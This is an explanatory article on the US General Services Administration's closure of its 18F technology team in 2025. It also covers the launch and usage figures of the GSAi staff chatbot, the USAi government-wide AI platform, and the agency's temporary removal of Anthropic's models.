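# GSAi and the General Services Administration's AI plans after the closure of 18F

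## What was 18F, and why did GSA close it?

18F was a team of engineers, designers and purchasing specialists inside the US General Services Administration (GSA). Other federal agencies could hire it to help them buy, build and repair digital services. It opened in March 2014, and GSA closed it on 1 March 2025. A few weeks before the closure, the official who closed 18F had presented an "AI-first" strategy to his employees, and in March GSA gave its staff GSAi, an in-house AI chatbot. Critics linked these events and accused GSA of using AI to replace experts it had just dismissed.

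GSA is the federal government's landlord and purchasing office. As of January 2025, its buildings had more than 360 million rentable square feet, and its contracts covered over $110 billion in products and services (GSA, 2025). Its technology arm, Technology Transformation Services (TTS), housed 18F and runs several services that many agencies share. Login.gov lets the public sign in to different government websites with one account. FedRAMP reviews the security of a commercial cloud service once, so agencies can rely on that review instead of starting their own.

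The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) is the cost-cutting initiative associated with Elon Musk. President Trump created it by executive order in January 2025 and, as MeriTalk reported, turned the US Digital Service, a White House technology team as old as 18F, into the "U.S. DOGE Service".

### What 18F did

18F grew out of the Presidential Innovation Fellows, a programme that placed technologists from private companies in agencies for six to twelve months. According to *Evaluation of 18F* (2016), a report by GSA's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, officials at the White House and GSA began planning a permanent team in January 2013, at first under the name "Project X". A group of fellows launched the team in 2014. The name 18F comes from the address of GSA's headquarters, 1800 F Street.

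Much of the early work was plain software development. The team made a mobile app for the Department of Energy that let people in a disaster area find fuel and look up power outages. 18F was soon also advising agencies on how to buy software. For instance, it drafted the Department of Health and Human Services' request for bids on a child welfare data system, and it ran workshops on developing software in short cycles with frequent testing. By 2016 its executive director, Aaron Snow, hoped that 18F would eventually stop building things itself and concentrate on teaching and shared tools.

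18F never stopped building software. One of its last large projects was Direct File, an Internal Revenue Service (IRS) website that guided taxpayers through their federal return and filed it for free. 18F worked on it with the US Digital Service. The site was open to taxpayers in 12 states in 2024 and 25 states in 2025, according to Federal News Network's *After rocky history, GSA shuts down 18F office*. For the team's tenth anniversary in March 2024, GSA counted 455 completed projects for 34 agencies, plus work for the White House, the Library of Congress and the House of Representatives. The count does not separate small projects from large ones.

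### Who paid for it, and what the auditors found

18F was supposed to pay for itself. GSA covered 18F's running costs from the Acquisition Services Fund, a revolving fund made up of the fees GSA charges agencies for its purchasing services. 18F had to bill its clients enough to repay the fund in full, including overheads. It signed an agreement with each client and charged by the hour. In fiscal year 2016, rates ranged from $146 for junior staff to $205 for the most senior.

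For at least its first few years, 18F spent more than it earned. It spent $8.65 million in fiscal 2014 and collected nothing that year. In 2015 it spent $31.76 million and earned $22.26 million, and in the first nine months of fiscal 2016 it spent $41.33 million and earned $27.82 million. After the start-up year it was recovering only about 70 cents for every dollar it spent, and its cumulative loss had reached $31.66 million.

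The causes included revenue forecasts that 18F repeatedly missed, such as $84.18 million for 2016, and continued hiring, which took the staff from 33 people in April 2014 to 201 two years later. The former executive director told the inspectors that 18F hired because it lacked the people to accept every request. But staff were spending slightly more than half their time on work that no client paid for, such as promoting 18F, developing its brand and writing a timekeeping system, according to the office's summary, *GSA OIG Issues New Report on GSA's Management of 18F* (2016). The inspectors examined 202 client agreements and found that in many cases staff had started work before anyone had signed. GSA's management accepted all seven of their recommendations.

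Another inquiry followed in 2017, for the Office of Special Counsel, which handles disclosures by federal whistleblowers. GSA concluded that it could properly finance TTS from the fund, but that TTS's leaders had committed "gross mismanagement" and broken the statute that governs paid work between agencies.

Two later scandals are often mentioned alongside these, but neither can be attributed to 18F alone. In 2023 the inspector general found that officials had told agencies Login.gov met a federal standard for verifying identity when it did not. Federal News Network blames 18F for this, but GSA listed Login.gov as a separate TTS programme. The inspector general's warning was addressed to GSA and its purchasing arm, which were at a "critical juncture" in restoring trust, according to Government Executive's *GSA is at a 'critical juncture' to salvage faith in TTS* (2023). The inspector general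 also found that, over the three years to March 2025, managers across TTS had sidestepped the legal preference for veterans and appeared to have chosen some recruits in advance. This finding was published in July 2025, according to FedScoop's *GSA tech services arm violated hiring rules, misused recruitment incentives, watchdog says*, too late to have been a public reason for the closure in March.

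The fair criticism of 18F is therefore narrower than its reputation suggests. It was required to cover its costs but fell far short in its early years, when its bookkeeping was also poor. Federal News Network, though critical of the team, also said that 18F had regained some of its clients' trust over its last four years or so.

### The closure

On 24 January 2025 GSA named Thomas Shedd director of TTS and deputy commissioner of the Federal Acquisition Service, its purchasing arm, which includes TTS. Shedd is a mechanical engineer who had spent the previous eight years at Tesla, Musk's car company, building the software that runs its vehicle and battery factories. In March he also became chief information officer of the Labor Department, according to Nextgov/FCW's *TTS director tapped to serve as Labor CIO*, and held that job for a few months. He was on leave from Tesla throughout, which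 led ethics experts to ask about conflicts of interest.

Musk announced the end of 18F a month before it happened. On 31 January *The Daily Wire*, a conservative outlet, ran an article that portrayed the team as a left-wing stronghold and printed names and photographs of staff. Musk reposted it early on 1 February with the word "Deleted", and two days later he wrote "That group has been deleted". These dates come from 18F's *Appeal of Terminations and Request for Processing as Class Appeal* (2025), which is a legal filing by the dismissed staff and therefore partisan, but news reports confirm the substance. Nextgov/FCW's *GSA eliminates 18F* reports that one account Musk reposted called 18F a "far left government computer office" and pointed to Direct File.

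18F kept working through February. Late that month, managers moved sixteen of its people to other jobs in GSA, according to the appeal. At 1:01 a.m. on Saturday 1 March, Shedd emailed staff that GSA had identified the office as "non-critical" and was abolishing it through a reduction in force, the formal federal procedure for layoffs. The dismissed employees seem to have lost their email accounts immediately, and they phoned one another that night to find out what had happened. Their notices were dated 28 February and gave them sixty days, which they spent on administrative leave.

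Reports differ slightly on how many people lost their jobs. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Shutters Obama-Era Technology Office 18F* (2025) gives about 85, and a GSA employee gave Federal News Network the same figure. Two dismissed employees told Nextgov/FCW the number was about 90.

FedScoop's *GSA shutters 18F, possibly leaving agencies in the lurch* reported that Shedd's email cited two executive orders as the basis for the decision. The order of 11 February told agencies to prepare large-scale layoffs, which explains why GSA was cutting staff but not why it chose this team. The order of 10 February abolished a leadership school for senior civil servants and has no obvious connection with software. Shedd also cited a GSA memo on cutting "non-essential consulting", the closest thing in the email to a reason specific to 18F. GSA was then pressing agencies to end consulting contracts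 that produced only a report, research, coaching or some other "artifact". 18F's guides and workshops arguably fit that description, but Direct File, a working website on which people filed their taxes, does not. Shedd added that the decision came with "explicit direction from the top levels of leadership" in the administration and GSA.

Shedd made the financial argument five days later, at a staff meeting on 6 March. He said that 18F had fallen about $18 million short of covering its costs in fiscal 2024 and had lost another $5 million in fiscal 2025, five months into the year. He also said that its hourly prices were already at the very high end of the consulting market, and that raising them towards break-even would have made 18F one of the most expensive technology consultancies in the country. FedScoop's *GSA to reduce tech services arm by 50%, eliminate non-statutory work* reports his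 remarks. The former staff answer that they billed $250 an hour, that agencies wanted more of their time than they had to sell, and that the work "mostly paid for itself".

Those two accounts conflict less than they seem to. "Mostly" recovering costs still means a shortfall, and the rule from the start was full recovery. The figures for 2024 and 2025 are Shedd's own, though they fit the pattern the auditors documented a decade earlier. They don't establish that cost drove the decision, since Musk had declared the team deleted in early February for openly political reasons and Shedd gave other grounds in the email.

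The closure also left work unfinished, including a redesign of weather.gov and projects for the Justice Department. MeriTalk reported that GSA's inspector general planned to check in fiscal 2026 whether the agency had properly closed out 18F's agreements with its clients. None of the ten reports that the GSA Office of Inspector General issued between late August and late October 2026 covers this subject.

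### The rest of TTS

At the same meeting on 6 March Shedd told the remaining staff that TTS would soon be "at least 50% smaller". It would keep only work that law or policy required, that the administration regarded as critical and that GSA's leaders had made a priority. His list of survivors included:

- Login.gov, FedRAMP and Cloud.gov, a service that helps agencies move their software to the cloud
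- websites that the law requires
- the Integrated Award Environment and the office for regulatory oversight
- the Presidential Innovation Fellows, the U.S. Digital Corps and the Centers of Excellence, another consulting group

A place on the list gave little protection, as Shedd warned. In April he announced layoff notices for the Integrated Award Environment and the regulatory office, among others, according to Government Executive's *GSA preps for layoffs at TTS* (2025). About 130 people received notice that GSA intended to dismiss them, then waited eight months for the outcome. In December a federal judge enforced a temporary layoff ban that Congress had put in the law ending that autumn's government shutdown, and Shedd withdrew the notices, according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA backs off planned layoffs within its technology team after court order* (2025).

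By then TTS had shrunk well past the target. The inspector general put the reduction at 67 percent in that autumn's *Assessment of GSA's Management and Performance Challenges* (2025). The best figure for 2026 is GSA's February headcount of 312. Nextgov/FCW's *Federal CIO tapped for dual-hatted role at GSA* (2026) put the decline under Shedd at about 70 percent that month. Those two numbers imply that TTS had roughly a thousand people at the start of 2025, so the 85 or 90 in 18F were a small part of the loss.

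Shedd told the inspector general that TTS had made GSA's most aggressive cuts partly because of "its small size and political leadership". The inspector general criticised GSA as a whole for cutting staff widely before it had effective plans for reorganising, and said TTS now risked wasting money and serving its client agencies worse. But when Shedd left TTS in February 2026 to become a senior adviser on fraud prevention, GSA credited him in *Greg Barbaccia Appointed Acting Director of the Technology Transformation Services* with drastically lower operating costs and "great fiscal health".

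Barbaccia, the government's chief information officer, ran TTS for six months. According to Will (2026), in *DOGE alum, Treasury CIO Corcos adds three GSA jobs to his portfolio*, Sam Corcos had replaced him by late August; Corcos came into government through DOGE and is also the Treasury Department's chief information officer. His earlier projects included an effort to unify the API at the IRS. An API, or application programming interface, lets one program send requests to another and receive the answers. Agencies' software can also use an API to reach a company's AI model.

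In September 2026 Corcos asked several TTS employees to submit their résumés for possible reassignment elsewhere in GSA, and offered them deferred resignation or early retirement if they preferred to leave. They had until 19 October to decide (Will, 2026, *Some GSA tech workers may be reassigned, given option to leave agency*). The figure of 312 has probably fallen since.

### The appeal

On 28 May 2025 five former leaders of 18F appealed against the dismissals on behalf of about 80 colleagues. They asked the Merit Systems Protection Board, the independent body that hears federal employees' appeals, for their jobs back with full pay. Newsday noted that President Trump had recently fired the board's chairwoman.

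Part of the appellants' case is procedural. A reduction in force normally ranks employees by criteria such as length of service and lets those with higher standing compete for the jobs that remain. GSA limited the competition to 18F and abolished every job there, so no jobs remained to compete for. When staff asked for the ranking, GSA's layoff team replied that it had used "liquidation provisions", under which standing does not count. The appellants add that within about thirty days GSA's purchasing arm advertised positions much like those just abolished. If they can prove that, it weakens the claim that the government no longer needed the work.

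The appellants also say that officials singled them out for their supposed politics, for speaking up for diversity programmes, and for objecting when Shedd and DOGE staff sought administrator access to TTS systems without the usual vetting. Musk's posts are their best evidence for the claim about politics. The claim about access has some outside support: Nextgov/FCW reported that a longtime GSA employee resigned rather than give Shedd access to Notify.gov, the government's text-messaging service.

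The appeal was still pending before the board on the first anniversary of the closure, according to 18F (2026), now the name of a group of former staff. A different body may end up deciding it. In February 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, proposed in *Reduction in Force Appeals* (2026) to take over layoff appeals from the board, citing efficiency and lower costs. The former 18F staff accuse that office, among others, of unlawfully ordering their removal.

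## How does GSAi work, and how much did staff use it?

Employees type a request into GSAi, and a language model writes the answer. A language model is a program that has learned to produce text from large amounts of existing text. Companies such as Anthropic and Meta make the models, and GSA built the chat page and the controls around them. GSA opened the tool to all its staff on 20 March 2025, less than three weeks after it closed 18F. About a third of staff tried it in the first five weeks, most of them only a few times.

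### Where it came from

Work on GSAi began before DOGE existed, although several news reports in March 2025 described it as DOGE's chatbot. A small GSA technology team called 10x started the project in the summer of 2024, under President Biden, according to *Is AI about to replace thousands of government workers?* (Gülen, 2025). The team called it the 10x AI Sandbox, a sandbox being a closed-off environment for trying out software. 10x said the goal was to let federal agencies experiment with models from several companies in a secure, FedRAMP-compliant setting. The team did not intend it as an everyday assistant like ChatGPT, according to BGR's *DOGE Might Replace Some Government Workers With AI*, which relays reporting by *The Atlantic*.

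GSA had meanwhile been watching how its staff used public chatbots. It was among the first agencies to give employees a policy on them. Ten days before President Trump took office, GSA (2025) announced that it was expanding a staff pilot. The agency spent nearly a year testing public tools on non-sensitive tasks, according to *Inside GSA's AI Transformation*, an admiring trade article. GSA concluded that a well-designed chatbot could be of some help with 70–80% of common low-value tasks, such as summarising text or drafting documents. This estimate does not measure how much of the work a chatbot could do.

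Sources told *WIRED* that the chatbot had been in development for months and that DOGE greatly accelerated its release, according to *Elon Musk's DOGE is reportedly automating government tasks with an AI chatbot* (Nolan, 2025). GSA said in its launch announcement that it undertook the project because staff had asked for such a tool and commercial ones might not meet the government's security and privacy requirements.

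Both accounts can be true, since one explains why GSA wanted its own chatbot and the other explains why it launched that spring, but they suggest different ambitions. Nolan reports that DOGE hoped eventually to use GSAi to analyse contracts and purchasing data, which the launch version could not access.

About 150 employees tried GSAi in a February pilot, and by early March around 1,500 had access. GSA announced the general launch on 20 March, as MeriTalk reported, and asked all staff to test the tool and send feedback. An official who knew the project told FedScoop (*GSA debuts new generative AI tool for workers*) that the tool's main purpose was to get employees used to working with AI, and that GSA would judge it by adoption rather than by hours or workers saved.

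### What happens when an employee uses it

GSAi looks much like ChatGPT, with a box for typing a request, or prompt. At launch, employees could choose among three models, which Engadget's *DOGE has reportedly started rolling out a custom chatbot* lists as Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 v2, and Meta's Llama 3.2. Haiku, the smaller and cheaper of the two Anthropic models, was the default.

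GSAi sends the prompt to a managed model service, where a cloud provider runs the models and sends back text. GSA therefore did not need to train or run a model itself, and it could add or drop models without rebuilding the chatbot. The official told FedScoop that GSA wanted to avoid depending on a single vendor.

Nolan reports that GSAi had been "fine-tuned" to make it safe for government use. Fine-tuning usually means training an existing model further on selected examples, and there is little sign that GSA did this. *Accelerating government AI adoption with USAi*, GSA's account of how the chatbot developed, lists the safety measures as role-based access, privacy protections, guardrails and system prompts. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the software adds to every request. It steers the model's answers without changing the model.

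The model then writes a reply from the prompt and from what it learned in training. It could not look anything up in GSA's files because GSA had blocked the models from its knowledge bases. At first employees could not upload documents either, but they could paste text into the box. A staff memo barred them from pasting personal information, "federal nonpublic information" (which covered internal emails and work products), or "controlled unclassified information" (material that is not secret but that the government still has to protect). GSA also put controls in the software to stop people from sharing personal or sensitive details.

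The memo suggested using GSAi to draft emails, create talking points, summarise text and write code. Suppose a contracting officer wants to know how a new government purchasing rule affects small businesses. She pastes in the text, asks for a summary of the relevant changes and leaves the model set to Haiku. GSAi sends her request to the model service and displays the summary it returns. She still has to check the summary against the rule, because language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they present false information as fact. GSAi's help page warned early users about hallucination and biased answers.

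If the rule is still a draft that only GSA staff have seen, the model could summarise it just as well. But the memo forbids her to paste it in because the draft is "pre-decisional", meaning it is part of a decision the agency has not yet made.

Much office work requires knowledge of a particular project, which GSAi does not have. This may be why one employee told *WIRED* that it was "about as good as an intern" and gave "generic and guessable answers".

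The ban also seems inconsistent with GSA's security argument, because the agency built a safer alternative to commercial chatbots and then told staff to keep sensitive material out of it. GSA could reasonably argue that people make mistakes, and that a mistake does less harm in a system the agency controls. But at first GSAi was no more useful than a public chatbot for the work that most needed a secure tool.

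Besides the chat page, GSAi had an API for GSA's own programs and an administration console for comparing models. Zach Whitman, GSA's chief AI officer, described the console at an event that Dille covered for MeriTalk. GSA could put questions about procurement to a model, measure how well it answered and repeat the test over time to see whether its performance had drifted. If a model did badly, GSA could consider fine-tuning it or adding retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant documents and supplies them to the model with the question. Whitman wanted to tell staff what each model was good for, instead of just giving them a general warning to check their facts.

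### What changed after the launch

By the summer of 2025 GSAi offered models from OpenAI and Google as well as Anthropic, according to FedScoop's *GSA is planning to bring its chatbot to the rest of government*. GSA was also evaluating Grok, the model made by Musk's company xAI, but Whitman said the agency was not trying to put it into operation.

In September 2025, *AI strategies and compliance plan* (Whitman, 2025) described the staff chatbot as part of USAi, the platform GSA had opened to other agencies a month earlier. Two fellows, a product manager and an engineer, had worked on turning the prototype into a finished product. The engineer stabilised the code and added accessibility features.

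The rules on what staff could enter seem to have loosened too. Whitman's plan lists summarising meeting notes among the chatbot's uses, although the March memo had told employees not to paste in notes of internal meetings. The plan also lists retrieving policy guidance for staff and helping new recruits navigate GSA's policies and IT procedures. The chatbot could do neither well without access to GSA's documents, unless somebody pasted in the relevant pages first.

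The ability to swap models proved useful in 2026. On 27 February, GSA announced that it was removing Anthropic from USAi after President Trump directed all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. A federal court in California paused the directive on 26 March. GSA then withdrew its announcement and said it would offer Anthropic's models in the staff chatbot. Anthropic had supplied GSAi's default model at launch, so a chatbot that relied on that company alone would have been seriously disrupted.

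### What GSA's evaluation found

The best evidence on how much people used GSAi comes from GSA itself, in a 2025 evaluation called *Learning about GSA employees' GenAI usage and support needs*. It refers to the tool as "GSA chat". The evaluators had three sources:

- the chatbot's own logs for its first five weeks, from 21 March to 25 April 2025
- an online survey, open to all staff from 5 May to 2 June, which 281 people answered
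- six follow-up interviews with people who had taken the survey

The logs showed that 3,959 employees had used GSAi at least once. GSA put this at 35% of its workforce, which it estimated at 11,452 by subtracting the 1,661 employees who had accepted deferred resignation from the 13,113 on its books at the end of April. The share would be 30% of everyone on the books.

The median user sent only six prompts in the five weeks. GSA offered a choice of models and asked everyone for feedback, but about 82% of users never switched from the default model, and only 16% ever gave feedback on an answer.

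The evaluators grouped employees by how often they used GSAi. The table shows each group's share of the workforce, its share of survey respondents, and the barrier its members chose most often.

| Use of GSAi | Share of GSA staff | Share of survey | Main barrier to using it more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | about 65% | 26% | AI not useful for their work, or they used another AI tool |
| Tried it, but less than weekly | 24% | 38% | Quality of the answers |
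| Weekly | 9% | 22% | Missing features and inaccurate content |
| At least daily | 2% | 14% | Missing features |

Only about one employee in forty answered the survey, and daily users were overrepresented, making up 14% of respondents but 2% of the workforce. The logs are therefore a better measure of how many people used GSAi, and the survey is mainly useful for learning what different kinds of users thought of it.

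A third of survey respondents named inaccurate content as a barrier, and a third named poor output. The most common complaint, from 52%, was that GSAi was not part of the software they already worked in. This follows fairly directly from the design, which required employees to leave their document or email, open a separate page, paste in whatever the rules allowed and then copy the answer back.

People who had used GSAi mainly used it for drafting and editing, summarising and research, and they most often said its benefit was saving time. Those who used AI more often were more likely to believe that GSAi would make them more productive. This doesn't show that GSAi did make them more productive, because people who expect a tool to help are more likely to keep using it.

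Of the 72 respondents who had never tried GSAi, 33 had used no AI chatbot or similar tool during the period. They tended to think that AI was of no use in their work, and the drawback they chose most often was that people would rely on it too much and think less critically. The other 39 used AI but preferred a different product. The evaluation lists Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT among the tools available at the time, so low use of GSAi does not necessarily mean that staff were avoiding AI.

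Many respondents also wanted guidance on what they were allowed to do with AI. This was among the most popular kinds of training both for people who avoided AI altogether and for those who used GSAi occasionally or weekly. The evaluators recommended clearer rules, job-specific examples, closer links with other office software and a consistent way to track every AI tool staff use.

GSA had set out to learn about usage, barriers and training needs. It did not test whether GSAi's answers were correct or measure how much time they saved. The evaluators also had no analysis plan stating, before they looked at the data, what they would compare, so the differences between the smaller groups are tentative.

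### Did half the staff use it every day?

In July 2025 Stephen Ehikian, GSA's acting administrator, said on average 50% of employees were using GSAi "every single day". He did not explain where the number came from, according to FedScoop's *GSA acting head says nearly half of agency workforce is using GSAi*. The logs for March and April showed daily users at 2%.

The two figures describe different periods, so the earlier one cannot prove the later one wrong. Use could have grown in between, since GSA had been urging staff to take up the tool. But the growth would have to be extraordinary, from roughly 230 daily users to more than 5,700 in about three months, based on GSA's own estimate of its workforce. The trade article, from around the beginning of June, put "active use" at roughly 30% of staff, and even that may just be the 3,959 people who had tried GSAi by late April, divided by the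 full headcount.

Ehikian may have been counting everyone who had ever opened the chatbot, though this is a guess. A rise from 35% in April to 50% in July would be unremarkable on that measure. GSA could easily settle this by publishing daily counts from its logs. Until it does, the 50% figure is weak evidence of daily use.

He said staff used GSAi to write descriptions of properties before putting them on the market, and contracting officers used it to review contracts. Others used it to learn to program and to build small internal tools.

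At the same event Ehikian said that automation had saved GSA more than 300,000 hours of work in the first half of 2025. He was answering a question about AI's benefits, but the savings came from robotic process automation, a separate programme from the chatbot. Robotic process automation is software that carries out routine office steps, such as copying figures from one system into another, and it does not need a language model. GSA already had a well-established practice in it, which it had offered to other agencies.

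The latest figures have a similar problem. In June 2026 Michael Lynch, GSA's deputy administrator, said that about 70% of employees regularly used AI, up from around 15% when the Trump administration took office, according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA's AI adoption is driving significant time savings, officials say* (2026). He equated this with about 400,000 hours of automation. He counted another 500,000 hours from employees identifying tasks that GSA could drop or simplify, which need not involve AI.

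Lynch was talking about AI tools in general. GSA's 2025 inventory of AI uses lists Gemini for Google Workspace separately from GSAi. Gemini works inside the email and document software that staff already use, so some of the growth probably came from it. The 400,000 hours also average only about 35 per person across a workforce of 11,452, which is less than one working week.

GSA may publish better usage figures. It can see how many people use USAi and for what, and in February 2026 Whitman promised a public report on the platform's first six months, according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA aims to publish results on USAi program, official says* (2026). He said GSA owed the public "some transparency" about whether USAi was working.

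## What became of the plans for AI coding agents and a government-wide platform?

On Monday 3 February 2025, just under four weeks before he closed 18F, Thomas Shedd told TTS staff what he wanted them to build. GSA opened USAi, a government-wide AI platform, that August, but does not seem to have released a coding agent of its own. A pilot covered part of Shedd's plan for a central store of contracts. It is unclear what became of his most disputed idea, connecting Login.gov to other agencies' records.

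### The meeting

Shedd wanted GSA to run like a "startup software company", according to WIRED's *Elon Musk Ally Tells Staff ‘AI-First’ Is the Future*. He attributed the "AI-first strategy" to Stephen Ehikian, the acting administrator. The fullest account of the meeting is 404 Media's *Things Are Going to Get Intense*, which draws on a recording. Between them, the two reports cover four proposals:

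- AI coding agents, meaning software that uses a language model to write, edit and explain program code, for every agency
- a central place to keep government contracts so that GSA could analyse them
- automation of much of the government's office work, especially finance tasks
- a link between Login.gov and agencies that hold personal data, such as Social Security

404 Media initially reported that the coding agents would be trained partly on government contracts. But in remarks it later quoted, Shedd treated the agents and the contract store as separate projects. That makes more sense, since contracts contain little code to learn from.

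The Login.gov proposal caused the most trouble. Shedd pointed out that Login.gov was not connected to Social Security or any other government system, "even though we're part of the government". He wanted agencies with personal data to provide secure APIs so that Login.gov could verify identities and catch fraud. He said only an internal technology team could do the work.

An employee objected that the Privacy Act forbids agencies from sharing personal information without consent, and staff called the project "an illegal task". Shedd replied that they should "try to get consent" but "still push forward and see what we can do". The objection did not rule out every version of the project, because the Act has exceptions and Login.gov could ask people for consent when they sign in. Going ahead without consent or an exception would have been unlawful.

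### Coding agents

GSA first approved Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, but soon withdrew the approval for further review, *WIRED* reported in February 2025. The agency then turned to GitHub Copilot, a similar product from Microsoft. No AI coding tool had FedRAMP authorisation at the time, which was an obstacle because these tools usually send parts of a program to a company's servers, and federal code can reveal how a system protects its data.

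GSA tried to shorten the queue with FedRAMP 20x, a more automated security review. It also stopped requiring AI services to have an agency sponsor before the review could start. But GSA gave priority to "conversational AI engines" (chatbots) for routine use by federal workers, according to its *AI in Action* (2025). It expected to finish the first three of these authorisations in January 2026, at the "Low" level, for systems where a breach would do limited harm.

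By September 2026, agencies could use some of OpenAI's ChatGPT models in FedRAMP-authorised environments, according to GSA (2026). These models can write code, but a coding agent also has to read and change an agency's files, which creates additional security risks.

Meanwhile, GSA's engineers could ask GSAi to draft code and paste the result into their own programs. By about June 2025, some developers had used the API to connect the chatbot to their coding software, according to *Inside GSA’s AI Transformation*. This was fairly close to what Shedd had described, at least inside GSA. A month later, Ehikian told FedScoop that GSA was still "looking at" coding agents, among other products.

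GSA was also developing the ReDux Toolkit, which is meant to help move old systems to newer programming languages and document what those systems do. In its 2025 inventory of AI uses, GSA listed the toolkit as "pre-deployment", so staff were not yet using it in their work.

Other agencies got code generation as a feature of USAi. Their programmers can ask a model for code or use the API to build their own tools. That is less than the ready-made agents Shedd promised. It is also unclear whether GSA's own engineers ever received Copilot.

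### Contracts, finance and Login.gov

The inventory lists a smaller project similar to the contract store, a pilot called the Content Management Analysis System. It extracts data from PDF, Word and Excel files and lets staff search them in plain language. But it covers IT purchasing documents, while Shedd had spoken of contracts in general.

Two related tools were still in development. One would sort the 20 to 50 documents that a contracting officer reviews for each purchase. The other would copy contract details into GSA's purchasing system, a job that takes 45 minutes to an hour per contract. GSA hoped to cut that time by 80%.

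The finance projects were at the same early stage. GSA was working on a chatbot to answer routine questions for its finance office and on software to read invoices and receipts. The 400,000 hours that Michael Lynch credited to automation are a total for the whole agency, so they don't measure how much finance work GSA automated.

The inventory describes an AI system for Login.gov that compares a person's selfie with the identity document they upload and checks that the selfie shows a live person. The system uses material the user supplies, whereas Shedd wanted Login.gov to consult records that other agencies already held. It is not clear whether GSA ever built the link to Social Security.

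In September 2026 the White House's Office of Management and Budget ordered agencies across the government to use Login.gov, as Will reported. A connection to other agencies' data could therefore affect far more people than it would have in 2025.

### From AI.gov to USAi

The plan for a government-wide platform became public by accident in June 2025, when reporters found an early version of a website called AI.gov in code that TTS had posted on the code-sharing site GitHub. The page promised "three powerful AI tools" on one platform. According to 404 Media's *GitHub is Leaking Trump’s Plans to 'Accelerate' AI Across Government*, these included a chatbot, an API and an analytics feature, later called the Console, that would show how much a particular team was using AI. The API would connect to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The code also showed work on Meta's Llama and on Bedrock,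 Amazon's service for running several companies' models. The launch was planned for 4 July.

That date passed without a launch. Later in July, Whitman described a "next iteration" of GSAi that other agencies could use. He told FedScoop that agencies were all "building the exact same thing." An official at another agency said the government's chief AI officers had discussed the idea, and named data protection and security as possible concerns.

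GSA launched USAi on 14 August 2025, with a chatbot, an API and a console. TTS had written the AI.gov code and built USAi with GSA's internal IT office, so AI.gov was very probably an earlier name for the same project. 404 Media had reported that Shedd wanted tools the rest of the government would have to use, but agencies can choose whether to join USAi.

### How an agency uses it

An agency signs a memorandum of understanding with GSA, which then sets up a dedicated environment for it. In this "multi-tenant" design, many agencies share the underlying system, but each has its own users and settings. GSA runs the infrastructure, so an agency can start without building a chatbot or negotiating separately with every AI company.

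Suppose a small agency wants help summarising letters from the public. A few employees try the job with different models in the chatbot. The agency's managers then use the console to run the same test questions through each model and compare the answers. If one model does well, a programmer can use the API to connect it to the software that already handles the letters. The console also shows how much employees use the system.

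By April 2026, the available models included products from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI, according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA to require agencies to pay for USAi* (2026). In July 2025, GSA had only been evaluating xAI's Grok.

According to FedTech (2025), USAi imposes no safety limits beyond those built into the models, and agencies can add their own or rely on the vendor's. GSA, however, lists system prompts and guardrails among the platform's safety measures. Both descriptions could be right if GSA supplies default settings that agencies can change.

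### Take-up and testing

In its budget request of 3 April 2026, GSA reported that 15 agencies were on USAi and others were on a waiting list. By 11 June the number had passed 25, and Lynch said GSA planned to add another 60 by the end of the year, MeriTalk reported. That would mean adding more than twice as many agencies in under seven months as in the first ten.

Several thousand federal employees had used USAi by May 2026, according to GovExec (2026). GSAi, which now runs on USAi, attracted nearly 4,000 users in its first five weeks. If the May figure includes GSA's own staff, USAi may have had few users at other agencies.

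Low numbers don't necessarily mean USAi failed, because Lynch presented it as a place to experiment before buying AI products at a discount elsewhere. An agency that liked what it tried might well leave. The number of agencies that bought something after a trial would be a better measure of success.

GSA has also partnered with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the AI testing group at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), to evaluate models. The centre will supply tools and advice on methods, help GSA choose and interpret benchmarks, and support tests in real federal work. GSA says the two agencies also plan to write guidelines and checklists that others can use.

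This could help, because a model's score on a public benchmark is a poor guide to whether it can summarise a purchasing rule correctly, and most small agencies can't run good tests themselves. But the announcement set no timetable and did not commit GSA to publishing results for individual models.

### Anthropic's removal and return

GSA gives agencies access to AI in two ways, through USAi and through OneGov. Under OneGov, a programme that began in April 2025, GSA negotiates discounts by treating the whole government as a single customer. In August 2025 GSA secured ChatGPT and Claude for $1 per agency. The Claude offer ran for up to a year, according to GSA (2025).

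On 27 February 2026, GSA announced Anthropic's removal from USAi and dropped the company from the Multiple Award Schedule, its main catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts. The head of GSA's purchasing arm said the OneGov deal was also over, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026).

The dispute had begun at the Pentagon. Anthropic said talks there broke down over safeguards against using its technology for mass surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. President Trump accused the company of trying to "strong-arm" the government and ordered the ban. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security.

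Anthropic sued, and Judge Rita Lin paused these measures on 26 March. Her order restored the earlier position but did not require anyone to buy from Anthropic. Lin (2026) wrote that the Pentagon could still move to other AI providers if it did so lawfully. GSA reversed its decision on 3 April, so Anthropic's models were missing from USAi for about five weeks at most.

Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August, mostly in Anthropic's favour. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech and denied it the notice that due process requires. She also found Hegseth's designation "arbitrary and capricious", the legal term for a decision without a proper basis. The government won on the separation of powers and on claims against agencies that had taken no action or only temporary measures, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban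 Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026).

Anthropic's original OneGov offer was running again by then, and the company extended it to the end of October. On 27 October GSA announced a new agreement that lasts until January 2029, a longer deal than the one Anthropic had lost. FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026) noted that the company was still fighting the Pentagon in court.

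### Who pays now

On 1 September 2026, GSA updated its website to show that USAi was no longer free. GSA had written in its April budget request that it would start recovering the platform's costs from its users in fiscal 2027. USAi had previously relied on the Federal Citizen Services Fund, which gets money from Congress and payments from agencies.

The new price is a "platform fee plus passthrough usage costs", so agencies pay GSA for the service and also cover what the AI companies charge for their use. GSA's *Buy SI*, a price list last updated on 25 November 2026, still gives no amount for the fee. (GSA's website now uses "SI", for "super intelligence", instead of "AI".) According to USAi's site, the free trial has ended and rates will follow soon.

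The same list shows what agencies pay if they buy directly from the AI companies. Some offers give a discount on tokens, the small pieces of text these companies count to measure and bill use.

| Product | Price for federal agencies | Offer lasts until |
|---|---|---|
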